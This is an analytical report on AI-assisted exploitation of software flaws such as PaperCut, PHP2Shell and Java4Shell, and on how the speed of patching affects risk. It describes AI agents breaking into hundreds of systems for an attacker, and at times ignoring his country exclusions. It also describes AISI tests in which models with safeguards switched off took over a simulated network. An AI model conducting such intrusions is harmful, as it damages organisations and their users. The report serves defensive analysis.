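The fullest account of an AI-assisted attack on known flaws is GreyNoise's timeline of a campaign that exploited two flaws in PaperCut's software. PaperCut disclosed them on 27 August 2026, after attackers had already exploited them as zero-days. Four days later, another attacker, probably a Russian speaker, began the campaign, which was much larger than the earlier attacks. GreyNoise had been watching one of this attacker's servers since July.

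| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its security advisory |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker sets up a workspace for the project |
| 31 August, 18:39 | The attacker first runs code on a victim's server, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | The attacker has administrator control of that victim's whole network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | AI agents start the main campaign |
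| 1 September, 23:12 | The day's last successful break-in brings the total to more than 223 PaperCut systems |
| 2 September, 15:45 | The last recorded break-in brings the total to at least 440 |

The attacker went from an empty workspace to a first victim in three hours and 55 minutes. In the main campaign, hundreds of AI agents broke into 11 organisations in one 26-second burst. They were slower overall, entering 78 organisations in the first hour and averaging about 14 systems an hour over the whole campaign. GreyNoise could not identify the owners of some of the 440 systems. The rest belonged to 395 organisations in 48 countries.

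GreyNoise found that the agents ran on OpenAI's Codex software, using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek instead of one of OpenAI's own. DeepSeek is known for inexpensive models whose weights anyone can download. The safeguards that US companies build into their most advanced models could not have stopped an attacker who did not use those models. A second security company, Blackpoint Cyber, examined files recovered from the attacker. Its *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* reports that the attacker used AI throughout both the development work and the management of the campaign, including to keep track of finished tasks and next steps.

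A person was still in charge. The timeline shows that the system asked the attacker for permission to continue at one point, and GreyNoise describes the agents as acting under the attacker's direction. However, the agents did not always follow instructions. The attacker had excluded 28 countries, including Russia and China, but GreyNoise's table of victims lists 20 systems in eight of them. GreyNoise did not know why. Some victims may have been in a different country from the one listed in the attacker's location database.

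During the period that GreyNoise observed, the attacker collected passwords or other credentials from 280 of the 440 systems and more sensitive system secrets from 147, but gained administrator control of the whole network at only 12 organisations. Gaining that control took between five and 144 minutes, including seven minutes at one US high school.

The low number has two possible explanations. One is that good security stopped the agents, which would mean the remaining victims were reasonably safe from further intrusion. GreyNoise emphasises that ordinary security measures still helped, and Cloudflare's filter stopped the attacker in at least one case. But the attacker also left many systems alone for days after entering them, and may not have got round to the remaining victims. They would then have been in the same position as organisations with an unnoticed backdoor after Log4Shell.

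AI agents had therefore eased, but not ended, the shortage of people that may have limited the damage in 2022. One attacker using them could enter hundreds of systems in two days and take over some networks within minutes, but did not pursue every victim. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker planned to steal data, install ransomware or pass the access to someone else.

There is also no comparison with a similar attacker working without AI. Criminals have long used ordinary programs to attack many systems at once, as the botnets did with Log4Shell. The campaign is better evidence that AI helped with the slower work of developing the exploits and adapting the attack when something failed. For example, the system once found and fixed a bug in its own software and continued.

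The victims' main problem was the delay before they installed the fix. The attacker started four days after the advisory, whereas organisations took a median of 43 days to fix an exploited flaw completely in 2025, according to Verizon. Even if the attacker had needed another week to develop the exploits by hand, many of the same systems would probably still have been vulnerable.

Education accounted for 204 of the 440 systems. GreyNoise thinks this probably reflects who buys PaperCut, since the attacker seemed to take whatever victims were available.

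### What a rumour can reveal

The tool that Google found and the PaperCut attacker both started from published information. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, reported using AI agents that could find an exploitable flaw from much less, "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). Someone else who had heard the same rumour could have exploited the flaw well before the public patch.

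This was a maintainer's own test, not an observed attack. It is also a single case, reported by someone who knows open source software well and could recognise a correct answer. An attacker following rumours would waste time on false ones and on nonexistent flaws reported by agents, like those in many of the AI-generated reports sent to Log4j's maintainers. But checking a false lead takes an attacker little effort when an agent does most of the checking.

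The programmer Simon Willison, also quoted by Schneier, concluded that existing open-source embargo practices may no longer work. An embargo assumes that the technical details are the dangerous information, so the people who know them can keep them private while others hear only that a security update is coming. If an agent can work out those details from a component's name and the general kind of problem, the members of an embargo have to hide these too, which becomes harder with every company that joins.

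The public proposal to fix Log4Shell, dated 30 November 2021, had a title about limiting the use of JNDI, which showed outsiders both the component and the kind of problem. A reader using the AI agents of 2026 might have recognised the proposal's significance without knowing the 2016 research. This strengthens the case for preparing such fixes in private.

It also weakens the case for the broad embargo that Apache rejected. If Apache had told product makers in advance, any of their employees could have let slip that Log4j had a serious problem with lookups. In 2021 an outsider would still have needed some expertise to turn that remark into an attack. A shorter embargo with fewer members would make leaks less likely, but most product makers could not start work until the day attackers learn of the flaw.

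A commenter on Schneier's post lists several of Madhavapeddy's proposals for open source projects, including private development, continuous releases and filters that block attacks until users can update. Continuous releases would make fixes available sooner after they are written, but would help less with software at the end of a long dependency chain, like the clinics' appointment system. Filters can help sooner, but in December 2021 attackers found ways around them within days.

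Maintainers can also use AI agents, for example to look for related flaws and test a fix before release. With such agents, Apache might have discovered before publishing 2.15.0 that its first fix was incomplete. But according to the same commenter, Madhavapeddy said that small projects did not yet have access to the most advanced models and asked for access on behalf of the OCaml team.

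## The flaws of 2025 and 2026 compared with Log4Shell

Several later flaws were named after Log4Shell, including React2Shell in December 2025, PHP2Shell in October 2026 and Java4Shell in November 2026. All three let attackers run code remotely and were in software that a great many organisations use. They differed widely in how hard they were to exploit, and so far none has spread the way Log4Shell did.

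### React2Shell

React is a free library, originally from Facebook, that programmers use to build web pages. Most React code runs in the visitor's browser, but a newer part, React Server Components, runs on the website's server. On 29 November 2025 the security researcher Lachlan Davidson reported to Meta, Facebook's parent company, that outsiders could run code on servers that used this part. The flaw, CVE-2025-55182, scored 10.0 for severity, the same as Log4Shell.

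The cause was similar too. The server rebuilt objects from visitors' data without checking it properly, the kind of unsafe deserialisation that researchers had warned about in Java since 2015. There was no memory error, so the same method worked reliably on many sites. New sites built with Next.js, a popular framework based on React, were vulnerable by default.

React's developers used a short embargo, which Apache had considered impractical for Log4j. They prepared the fix with a few large hosting companies, which could filter attacks on many sites at once. They published the fix and the advisory together on 3 December. Within hours, Amazon saw groups linked to China trying to exploit the flaw. Many of the first public exploits did not work, but a working one was available within about two days. Palo Alto Networks soon counted more than 30 affected organisations.

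### PHP2Shell

PHP, a programming language for websites, runs on about 70% of the sites whose server-side language is known, according to Poireault's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026). PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws that could let an outsider without an account take over a server. The flaws affect PHP versions as far back as 5.4, released in 2012.

Researchers at Calif, a Californian security company, and Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, found the flaws in August 2026 with OpenAI's Patch the Planet project. A small team of PHP maintainers had known about at least one of the flaws for two years, according to Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, but nobody had fixed it.

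The PHP Foundation planned to release the patches on 21 October at 14:00 UTC. The day before, someone posted partial details on the Hacker News forum. French public administrations, the Dutch national cybersecurity centre and the University of Vienna were among the organisations that took websites offline until they could install the fix.

Amazon later found that one of its honeypots had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, before the leak and four days before the patches. The attempt came through a commercial anonymisation service, which Amazon's researchers took as a sign of a malicious actor. This is fairly weak evidence, because researchers can use such services too. Amazon did not know how the sender had learned of the flaws. The sender could have heard about them from someone involved in the repair or found them independently. Like the three requests that Cloudflare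 saw on 1 December 2021, this was an isolated event that may have been a test.

More attempts reached Amazon's honeypots from about 02:00 UTC on 21 October, 12 hours before the planned announcement. They varied enough to suggest several attackers, who may have worked from the leaked details. Amazon could not tell whether the attempts would have succeeded on real systems.

Matthew Prince of Cloudflare reported thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours. The total then reached millions. By that measure, PHP2Shell spread about as fast as Log4Shell, but such counts include harmless scans. GreyNoise's *At The Edge Clear* (2026) traced roughly three-fifths of one week's Log4Shell traffic in August 2026 to a commercial service that checks for vulnerabilities.

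Two days after the patches came out, dozens of experts said none of the PHP2Shell attempts had succeeded (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*). Sophos had reported a successful attack and then retracted the report. Marcus Hutchins, of the security company Expel, said some companies were using "exploitation" to mean mass attempts with code that worked only in a laboratory.

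The main obstacle was address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which places a program's data at unpredictable locations in memory. PHP2Shell involved memory corruption, so an exploit usually had to find those locations before it could take control. The security company VulnCheck had bypassed ASLR but knew of no other public or commercial exploit that could do so.

CISA added both flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October, within a week of the patches. Two days later, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) recorded the first two successful exploitations on the company's sensors, both from the same address, among about 209,000 attempts since 21 October. GreyNoise could confirm a success only on sensors it had deliberately left vulnerable, so these figures do not give a success rate for real websites.

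In *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, Corvin (2026) reported on 28 October that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls after using PHP2Shell against targets in four countries. Corvin also reported that hackers linked to China had breached a network connected to the US government. If the firewalls were the same model, the attackers could have reused one exploit on all of them, as others did with VMware Horizon in 2022.

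Many sites may remain vulnerable for years. Greig reports that Censys, which scans the internet, counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions on 22 October and about one million on a fixed release. The first number may be too high, because some suppliers add security fixes without changing the version number. But the PHP project fixed only version 8.2 and later, so users of older versions have to upgrade.

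### How Calif found Java4Shell

On 17 November 2026 Calif published details of Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938), a flaw in Java itself. According to CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026), it was the second such announcement that week, after Ruby2Shell, a flaw in the Ruby programming language.

Otto (2026) reports in *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* that Quang Luong, a researcher at Calif, found Java4Shell while using OpenAI's coding assistant Codex to examine OpenJDK, the most widely used version of Java. The search took an hour. Calif's *Java4Shell* (2026) adds that Luong had a working exploit two hours later and that the AI use cost less than $200 in total.

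Those three hours of work relied on earlier experience. A few months before, while working on a different exploit, Luong had studied how Android's software for running apps arranges its memory. Calif's researchers also built procedures for its AI agents, and the agents then produced most of the later exploits almost on their own. The company calls this pairing of person and AI a "centaur hacker". The case is good evidence of what experts can do with AI, but weaker evidence of what a beginner could do.

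Other people had noticed the bug before Calif reported it to Oracle, which leads Java's development, on 24 October. A user reported unexplained Java crashes on GitHub on 9 June, and a contributor known as albertnetymk traced their cause on 8 September. CrowdSec counts 161 days from the first crash report to the fix. Attackers could also have read the June report, and an AI agent can search such reports for signs of a memory error far faster than a person.

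### Which Java systems were exposed

Java4Shell is a flaw in the OpenJDK code that decodes Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text. Programs use Base64 for sign-in details, file uploads and messages between computers. On some processors, OpenJDK decodes it with hand-written instructions that handle many bytes at once. Certain malformed text could make these instructions write outside the memory reserved for the result. Java's built-in checks against memory errors do not cover such low-level code.

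The faulty code reached Java 17 in January 2023. It affects Java 17.0.6 and later, including versions 21, 25 and 27, on servers with Intel processors from the Ice Lake generation onwards or AMD processors from Zen 4 onwards. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out servers with these processors, so the requirement excludes fewer systems than it might seem to. Systems with ARM processors and standard versions of Java 8 and 11 are not affected, so organisations with older systems escaped, as users of Log4j version 1 had escaped Log4Shell.

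An application is exposed only if an attacker can get it to decode Base64 with the faulty code. Calif showed that an attacker without an account could run code remotely on six products with default settings, including Keycloak (which manages sign-ins), Jira (work tracking) and Jenkins (software builds). On others, such as Elasticsearch, the attacker needed an account. CrowdSec points out that some of these products control access to other systems or hold the credentials for releasing software, so one break-in could lead to many more.

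### The first two weeks of Java4Shell

Oracle released fixed versions at 21:00 UTC on 17 November. The earliest archived copy of Calif's account is from 13 minutes later, according to GreyNoise's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938) Activity 2026* (2026). Users of Eclipse Temurin, another build of Java, received their fix on 18 November, after the details were public. On 17 November, Oracle also released an update for 652 flaws across its products, which gave many of the staff installing the Java fix other work to do.

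Applications often come with their own copy of Java, so the makers of the clinics' appointment software, for example, might have to release a new version even if each clinic had already updated Java elsewhere on its server. CrowdSec considers Java4Shell harder to fix than Log4Shell because there is no single file to replace. But administrators could easily mitigate the flaw by switching off the fast decoder in Java's settings. VulnCheck found that this stopped the memory corruption in the three Java versions it tested.

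GreyNoise had seen no attempts by 00:35 UTC on 18 November, more than three and a half hours after the fix. By the next morning, GreyNoise, Cloudflare and the security company WatchTowr had reported probes or attempts, but nobody had confirmed a successful attack, according to *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026).

CrowdSec, which collects reports of attacks from its users' servers, still saw no mass exploitation on 30 November. Its page dates the first attempt to 18 November in one place and 24 November in another. The company refined its detection rule on 24 November, so it may have stopped counting some earlier matches. From 25 to 29 November, the refined rule flagged one request, from a Microsoft address that CrowdSec considered safe. CrowdSec's public tracker showed about 20 to 35 attacking addresses a day over the same days, perhaps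 because some users still had the older rule.

These figures cover less than two weeks. GreyNoise's sensors recorded no successful use of PHP2Shell until almost a week after disclosure, and successful use of Java4Shell may take longer because its exploits need more adaptation.

### Two views of the new flaws

Calif considers Java4Shell a critical flaw in software on which nearly every important industry depends. It also sees the flaw as a result of complexity. The fast decoder helps the few applications that process enormous amounts of Base64, but OpenJDK's developers shipped it to everyone. Calif wants people to use AI to find and remove code they don't need. Log4j's JNDI lookups, added at one user's request, would have been a good candidate. Calif acknowledges that removing code is difficult because other software may depend on it in ways nobody has noticed.

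VulnCheck's Caitlin Condon is much less alarmed. In *Java4Shell CVE-2026-114938* (2026), she describes PHP2Shell and Java4Shell as combining "high drama, and comparatively low exploitability". She writes that announcements teased in advance by researchers can look more like marketing than sincere risk analysis, and that thousands of organisations then have to mount a large response. VulnCheck found it trivial to crash an affected Java server once the faulty code was reachable. Running code on the server was much harder, because the attacker also had to control how the application arranged its memory and get past ASLR.

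The two companies agree on most of the facts. Calif says there is no universal exploit, and Condon expects attackers to find working methods against particular applications. Calif's severity rating of 9.2 and Oracle's of 8.1 are closer than they look, because Calif used version 4.0 of CVSS and Oracle used version 3.1, which was also used for Log4Shell's 10.0. Oracle rated the attack complexity high, whereas Log4Shell's was low.

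Both companies also have commercial interests. Calif gains attention from a dramatic discovery, and VulnCheck sells information about which flaws deserve attention. VulnCheck had a full Java4Shell exploit ready for its customers two hours after Oracle's fix, so "low exploitability" can't mean that specialists need weeks to write an exploit. Condon's view is the better guide to how many systems attackers are likely to enter in the first days. But an organisation with an exposed Keycloak server should treat the flaw as urgent, because Calif has shown that the attack works on Keycloak.

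### What made Log4Shell spread at once

| | Log4Shell | React2Shell | PHP2Shell | Java4Shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How widely used | Log4j was in thousands of products | React is very common, but only sites using its server components were exposed | About 70% of websites whose language is known use PHP | Java is in much business software, but only some versions and processors were affected |
| How found | By an engineer at Alibaba Cloud | By an independent report to Meta | By Calif and Wiz, with AI | By Calif, with AI |
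| Whether a fix was ready | No, it came hours after the exploit code | Yes | No, details leaked a day early | Yes, by minutes for Oracle's versions |
| How hard to exploit | Easy, with one basic method for many products | Easy, with one method for many sites | Hard, because of memory protections | Hard, with a different exploit for each application |
| First attempts | Nine minutes after the exploit code, with possible tests eight days earlier | Within hours of disclosure | Four days before the fix | Within about a day and a half of the fix |
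| Confirmed harm | Several serious break-ins, including one at a US federal agency | More than 30 organisations affected within days | 24 firewalls and a US government-linked network | None by 30 November |

All four flaws were in popular software, and in each case attackers could reach at least some systems without an account. That was enough to attract attempts quickly, but not to make them succeed, as the first week of PHP2Shell showed.

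Log4Shell stood out because one basic method worked on very different products, and attackers already had tools for it. Of the three later flaws, only React2Shell had a similarly reusable method, and it led to dozens of break-ins within days, even though the fix was released before they began. It did not reach as far as Log4Shell because fewer systems used the vulnerable part of React. Most site owners could also check fairly easily whether they used that part, whereas Log4j was often hidden inside other products.

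Like Log4Shell, PHP2Shell affected an enormous number of systems and leaked early, but most attackers lacked an exploit that worked on ordinary servers. Java4Shell, like Log4Shell, was also present in copies of the software inside other products. But its finders kept their working exploits private, and users had a fix before most attackers knew about the flaw.

These last two advantages may be temporary. GreyNoise expects mass exploitation of Java4Shell to be difficult unless someone releases exploit code for a widely used application. If someone published an exploit for Keycloak or Jenkins, attackers with little skill could try it on every exposed copy of that product. Adapting an exploit to another product used to require an expert, but Calif's AI agents already do most of that work.

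## Judging how fast AI-assisted attacks could spread

AI shortens some stages of an attack through a flaw like Log4Shell more than others. Attackers have to learn of the flaw, obtain an exploit, find targets, adapt the exploit to each application and use the access they gain. Defenders have to learn of the flaw, find their copies of the software, wait for suppliers to release fixes, then test and install them. The Log4Shell record shows roughly how long most of these steps took before either side had AI agents.

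### The attackers' stages

| Stage | Log4Shell, without AI | What AI had changed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the flaw | Minutes after the post on Twitter. A fix had been public for over a week before that, but few people, if any, recognised what it meant | Agents can examine each fix as it appears, and one maintainer's agents found a flaw from little more than a rumour |
| Obtain an exploit | No time for anyone who copied the public code. About three days for BoundaryX, if it worked from the release candidate | Researchers wrote PaperCut exploits within a day, and an expert using AI wrote one for Java4Shell in two hours |
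| Find targets | Hours | Little, because ordinary scanning programs were already fast |
| Adapt to each application | Little work for simple attacks, but the wave against VMware Horizon began 40 days after Apache's fix | Agents can adapt an exploit and correct some of their own mistakes |
| Use the access | About a day for botnets, but weeks at the US organisation that lost 130 gigabytes of data | Between 5 and 144 minutes to take over a whole network, at 12 PaperCut victims |

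AI could save attackers little time in the stages that already took minutes or hours. It could save more before an exploit is public, when attackers must notice a fix and understand it, and after a break-in, when they must explore the victim's network. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes a tool that did the first kind of work, and the PaperCut attacker's agents did some of both.

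The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether advanced AI models can break into simulated company networks without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest network so far, which has stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and its GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while its GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit such use.

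The fastest successful attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The median cost of a successful attempt was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, attacking all 440 systems in the PaperCut campaign would have cost about $74,000. Real networks would differ from the simulated one, but this estimate suggests that an attacker short of skilled people could increasingly pay for computing instead.

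The simulated network had no security staff watching it, so the test cannot show whether the models would have been detected. The network was also smaller than most company networks, and a configuration error initially gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. The test is good evidence that AI can find a route through a reasonably well-protected network, but weaker evidence that attackers could do so against an alert defender.

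### The defenders' stages

| Stage | Log4Shell, without AI | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the flaw | Hours to a day for organisations that followed Twitter or official notices | Little |
| Locate copies | Quick for the few with good records, months or longer for others | AI tools can search code and look for unrecorded systems, but sealed products are still hard to inspect |
| Wait for suppliers | About six days for responsive projects and months for others, at each link in the chain | AI can help write and check a fix, but each supplier still has to release it |
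| Test | Up to four rounds in less than three weeks | AI can run tests, but someone has to decide whether to risk disruption |
| Install | Weeks or months, and never for some systems | Automatic updates help where a system can receive them |

The slow stages of defense depend more on other people. In the earlier example, five maintainers each took six days, one after another, so the clinics' fix took 30 days. If AI helped each maintainer finish in one day, the fix would take five days. But a maintainer who had abandoned a project would still delay everyone further down the chain, and each clinic would still have to stop its appointment system to install the update.

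The Cyber Safety Review Board described installing an upgrade as itself a risk decision, because organisations had to weigh possible disruption against the danger of waiting. AI can better inform that decision by testing the update in more situations, but the update could still break something. A hospital may reasonably accept less of that risk than an online shop.

### How much patching speed matters

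Suppose organisations patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 30 days. If attackers strike after t days, the share of systems still vulnerable is 2^(−t/30).

A system is exposed to attack for an average of (30 ÷ ln 2) × 2^(−s/30) days, where s is the number of days before attacks begin. This average is the sum of the share of systems still unpatched on each day from the start of attacks. It includes systems patched before then, which count as zero.

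| Attacks begin after | Share still vulnerable, 30-day half-life | Average exposure, 30-day half-life | Average exposure, 15-day half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 21.6 days | 5.4 days |
| 5 days | 89% | 38.6 days | 17.2 days |
| 4 hours | 99.6% | 43.1 days | 21.5 days |

If attackers take five days to start instead of 30, average exposure rises by 17 days. Cutting the delay to four hours adds less than five more, and even immediate attacks would raise exposure only to 43.3 days. But if attackers take four hours, halving the patching half-life to 15 days halves exposure, to about what it was when attackers took 30 days and organisations patched at the slower speed. Once attacks start before most systems are patched, defenders therefore gain much more from patching faster than attackers gain from starting sooner.

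A half-life of 30 days is a round number reasonably close to recent figures. Qualys found that 87.9% of instances were still open when CISA listed a flaw in 2025 and 35% were open 28 days later, which gives a half-life of about 21 days. Verizon found a median time to a complete fix of 43 days.

Average exposure is a good guide to risk only if attackers work through the vulnerable systems gradually. The next table assumes that attacks begin after four hours and that attackers then break into each remaining system after a random wait, unless its owner patches it first.

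| Average wait before a successful attack | Systems broken into, 30-day half-life | Systems broken into, 15-day half-life | Systems broken into, 1-day half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 13% | 7% | 0.4% |
| 30 days | 59% | 42% | 4% |
| 1 day | 97% | 95% | 53% |

If attackers need most of a year to reach a typical system, halving the patching time roughly halves the number of break-ins. If they need only a day, patching in 15 days instead of 30 makes almost no difference. In that case, defenders have to patch within hours or protect systems some other way until they can.

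Log4Shell probably belonged near the top of this table. Probes reached many systems within a day, but few are known to have led to serious break-ins. If AI makes it easier to adapt exploits and use the access they provide, attacks could move down the table even if the first probes arrive no sooner.

### Systems that nobody patches

Some systems never receive a fix. Check Point quotes a warning from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that some flaws are in technology that is out of support "and so can't receive updates". Qualys found that 9% of instances in 2025 had no near-term prospect of repair.

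Suppose 10% of systems are never patched, and organisations patch the rest with a half-life of 30 days. After t days, the vulnerable share is 10% + 90% × 2^(−t/30). If attacks begin after four hours, systems are exposed for an average of about 75 days in the first year, and the never-patched systems account for 36 of those days. Shortening the half-life to 15 days lowers the average to about 56 days, a cut of roughly a quarter. Over five years, the same improvement cuts the average by only 9%.

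In the long run, replacing old systems or taking them off the internet can matter more than patching other systems faster. If a flaw persists for a decade, as the Board expected of Log4Shell, most of the exposure may come from a small group of neglected machines.

The calculation also leaves out a good deal:

- Patching does not follow a single half-life. Zhang and colleagues found that 65% of affected Maven libraries were still vulnerable after three months and 50% after 308 days. A constant half-life of 308 days would have left just over 80% vulnerable after three months, so updates were quick at first and then slowed.
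- Filters and other mitigations can protect a system that nobody has patched, while a system that someone has patched may still contain an attacker's backdoor.
- Attackers can start before a fix exists, and no speed of patching would stop them.
- Systems differ in value and in how easily attackers can reach them. An organisation that patches its internet-facing servers first reduces its risk faster than the average suggests.
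- Developers keep installing old versions, so the number of vulnerable systems can rise again.

The calculation covers only one flaw at a time, which may be its most important limitation. Organisations fix many flaws with the same staff, so faster work on one can delay the others.

### Whether Log4Shell previews a world of nearly free exploits

If AI makes exploits very easy to produce, the Log4Shell attacks of December 2021 might show what to expect. The Board quotes the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, calling exploitation of Log4Shell "unbelievably simple". Attackers of every kind could copy a free exploit for software that was almost everywhere, and many did so within hours. Yet no known catastrophe followed. On this view, easy exploits lead to a great many attempts and a moderate number of serious break-ins, because the lack of an exploit was never the main thing holding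 attackers back.

The argument is strongest for the early stages. Log4Shell shows that attackers will use a free exploit almost immediately, and on a huge scale.

But Log4Shell is one unusual case. More than 40,000 flaws received CVE numbers in 2025, according to NCSC figures reported in Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. CISA's catalogue tracked about 400 newly exploited flaws, and around 40 of those were zero-days when attackers first used them. Google counted 90 zero-days that year, so the number depends on the method. On the NCSC's figures, attackers exploited about one flaw in 100, and about one in 1,000 as a zero-day. Even fewer also worked in the same way on thousands of products.

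If exploits took less work to write, attackers would probably use a larger share of flaws. Most of the additional flaws would be in less common software, or would need a different exploit for each application, as Java4Shell does. Defenders might therefore face many medium-sized emergencies at once, a situation that the record of one very large emergency, Log4Shell, does not cover.

A more serious objection is that AI may speed up the stages that limited the harm in 2021. If Log4Shell did little damage because attackers lacked the people to follow up on each break-in, it is weak evidence of how much damage attackers could do with AI agents to do that work. The results from PaperCut and AISI's simulated network make this a practical concern, though neither shows how often such agents would defeat an alert defender.

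The response is also difficult to repeat. Thousands of security professionals worked on Log4Shell at the same time, and an executive told the Board that "no one in the industry was sleeping that weekend". One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on it. Ten such efforts in a year would require about 165 people working full time. deSouza wrote in April 2026 that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already largely vanished, and that the main concern was now how many exploits organisations would face at once.

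Fixing ten flaws, however, may take less than ten times the work of fixing one. Much of the work in 2021 went into finding Log4j, and an organisation that has built a good inventory can use it again. Most flaws are also easier to find than one nested several archives deep. The department's total could therefore be well below 330,000 hours, but the staff would still have to test and install ten sets of updates.

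### AI-assisted defence

Defenders also have AI, and the best evidence that it helps them is in finding and fixing flaws. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November 2026 that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in the previous month. He also credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). AI may not have found all the Linux vulnerabilities, and some may have posed little danger.

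The British government has also tried AI on its own networks through Project DROMOS, a four-week pilot that officials then extended to live government systems. There it found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities", though Martin does not report how many proved genuine or how quickly staff fixed them. In a smaller but clearer example, AI tools found nine confirmed flaws in Apache's log4net.

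Finding more flaws also creates more work, at least for a time, because every organisation that uses the affected software has to install the patches. Greig reports that 2026 had more than 67,000 new CVE entries by late September, and that experts projected 96,000 by the end of the year. Attackers can also study the patches to develop exploits, so fixing an obscure flaw may expose users who don't update.

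There is much less evidence that AI helps organisations install fixes faster. Verizon's figures show that organisations fixed vulnerabilities more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, though the figures predate the most capable models. Britain has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents for cyber defence. That phase will focus on detecting and blocking attacks, which could still give organisations more time to patch. A further £70 million is for a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

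The NCSC expects the "structural advantage" to remain with defenders, because they own or operate their systems and can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. For instance, a software company can run an AI agent on its full source code before release, when outsiders cannot see the product. The NCSC adds that the advantage "is not a given" and depends on investment and disciplined adoption. The advantage applies least to a clinic that bought its software from a company that has since closed, because the clinic owns the server but cannot change the code.

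deSouza expects developers eventually to build AI checks into their normal work, making code harder to exploit than ever. In the meantime, attackers can use similar tools on software that nobody has yet strengthened. He calls this a "critical window of risk" but does not estimate how long it will last. The persistence of Log4j suggests that it will last longer for old systems than for new software.

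Digital Watch reports that the NCSC warned organisations using AI tools to find flaws about leaking sensitive information and giving language models too many permissions. It recommended that both AI and people check the results, and advised starting with systems that outsiders can reach, where real flaws are most urgent.

### Official forecasts

Horne warned in November of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents over the coming months. He said this was because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". The Five Eyes intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States had said in June that AI would transform both attack and defence within months rather than years.

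The NCSC has also made longer-term forecasts. Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review* that the agency considers it "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" normally means a probability of about 80 to 90%.

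According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC said in December, after AISI's test, that openly available models would probably reach similar capability during 2027. AISI says open models trail the most advanced ones by about four to six months. The forecast matters because anyone can run an open model without its developer's safeguards, and the PaperCut attacker already used a DeepSeek model. It is also the easiest forecast to check, since AISI could run the same test on open models next year.

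So far, attacks have increased less than known flaws. Martin writes that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discoveries. Google's figures for 2026 also show exploitation rising more slowly than disclosures. The NCSC's warnings deserve weight because it has access to classified intelligence. But outsiders cannot assess that intelligence, and the NCSC also wants organisations to act before an emergency, so its warnings are not enough to determine how large the rise in attacks will be.

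According to KBY Technologies, the agency cautioned that the AISI results do not prove that AI can already reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The agency considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet basic security standards. It also thought defenders could probably detect such attacks.

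### Official advice

After the test, the NCSC advised organisations first to remove internet access from any system that doesn't need it, then to patch the systems that remain exposed "within hours (rather than days)" and monitor them continuously for signs of a break-in. If staff can't scan, patch or monitor an exposed old system, the NCSC says they should plan to replace or remove it and meanwhile assume that attackers may already be inside.

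This fits the calculations above. Disconnecting a system removes its exposure immediately, even if no patch exists or nobody will ever apply one. Patching within hours matters most when attackers can break into a typical system in about a day.

For many organisations, patching within hours would require automatic updates. In May the NCSC had already told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", and Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that the agency recommended updating by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems. However, an organisation that installs every new version immediately may install a malicious one, a risk deSouza also notes for code libraries. A short delay gives others time to discover the problem but leaves known flaws open.

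Patching also doesn't prevent many common attacks. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large British organisations began with attacks on public-facing applications or remote services, phishing, or the misuse of valid accounts. An attacker with a stolen password may not need a software flaw. The NCSC therefore also recommends stronger sign-in methods, tested backups and practice in responding to incidents.

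In the United States, CISA has set shorter deadlines for the most urgent flaws. Under a directive issued on 10 June 2026, federal civilian agencies must consider whether a flaw is exposed to the public internet, whether attackers are known to be exploiting it, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026) reports that agencies have three days to fix the highest-risk flaws, and that CISA cited attackers' use of AI as a reason for the change.

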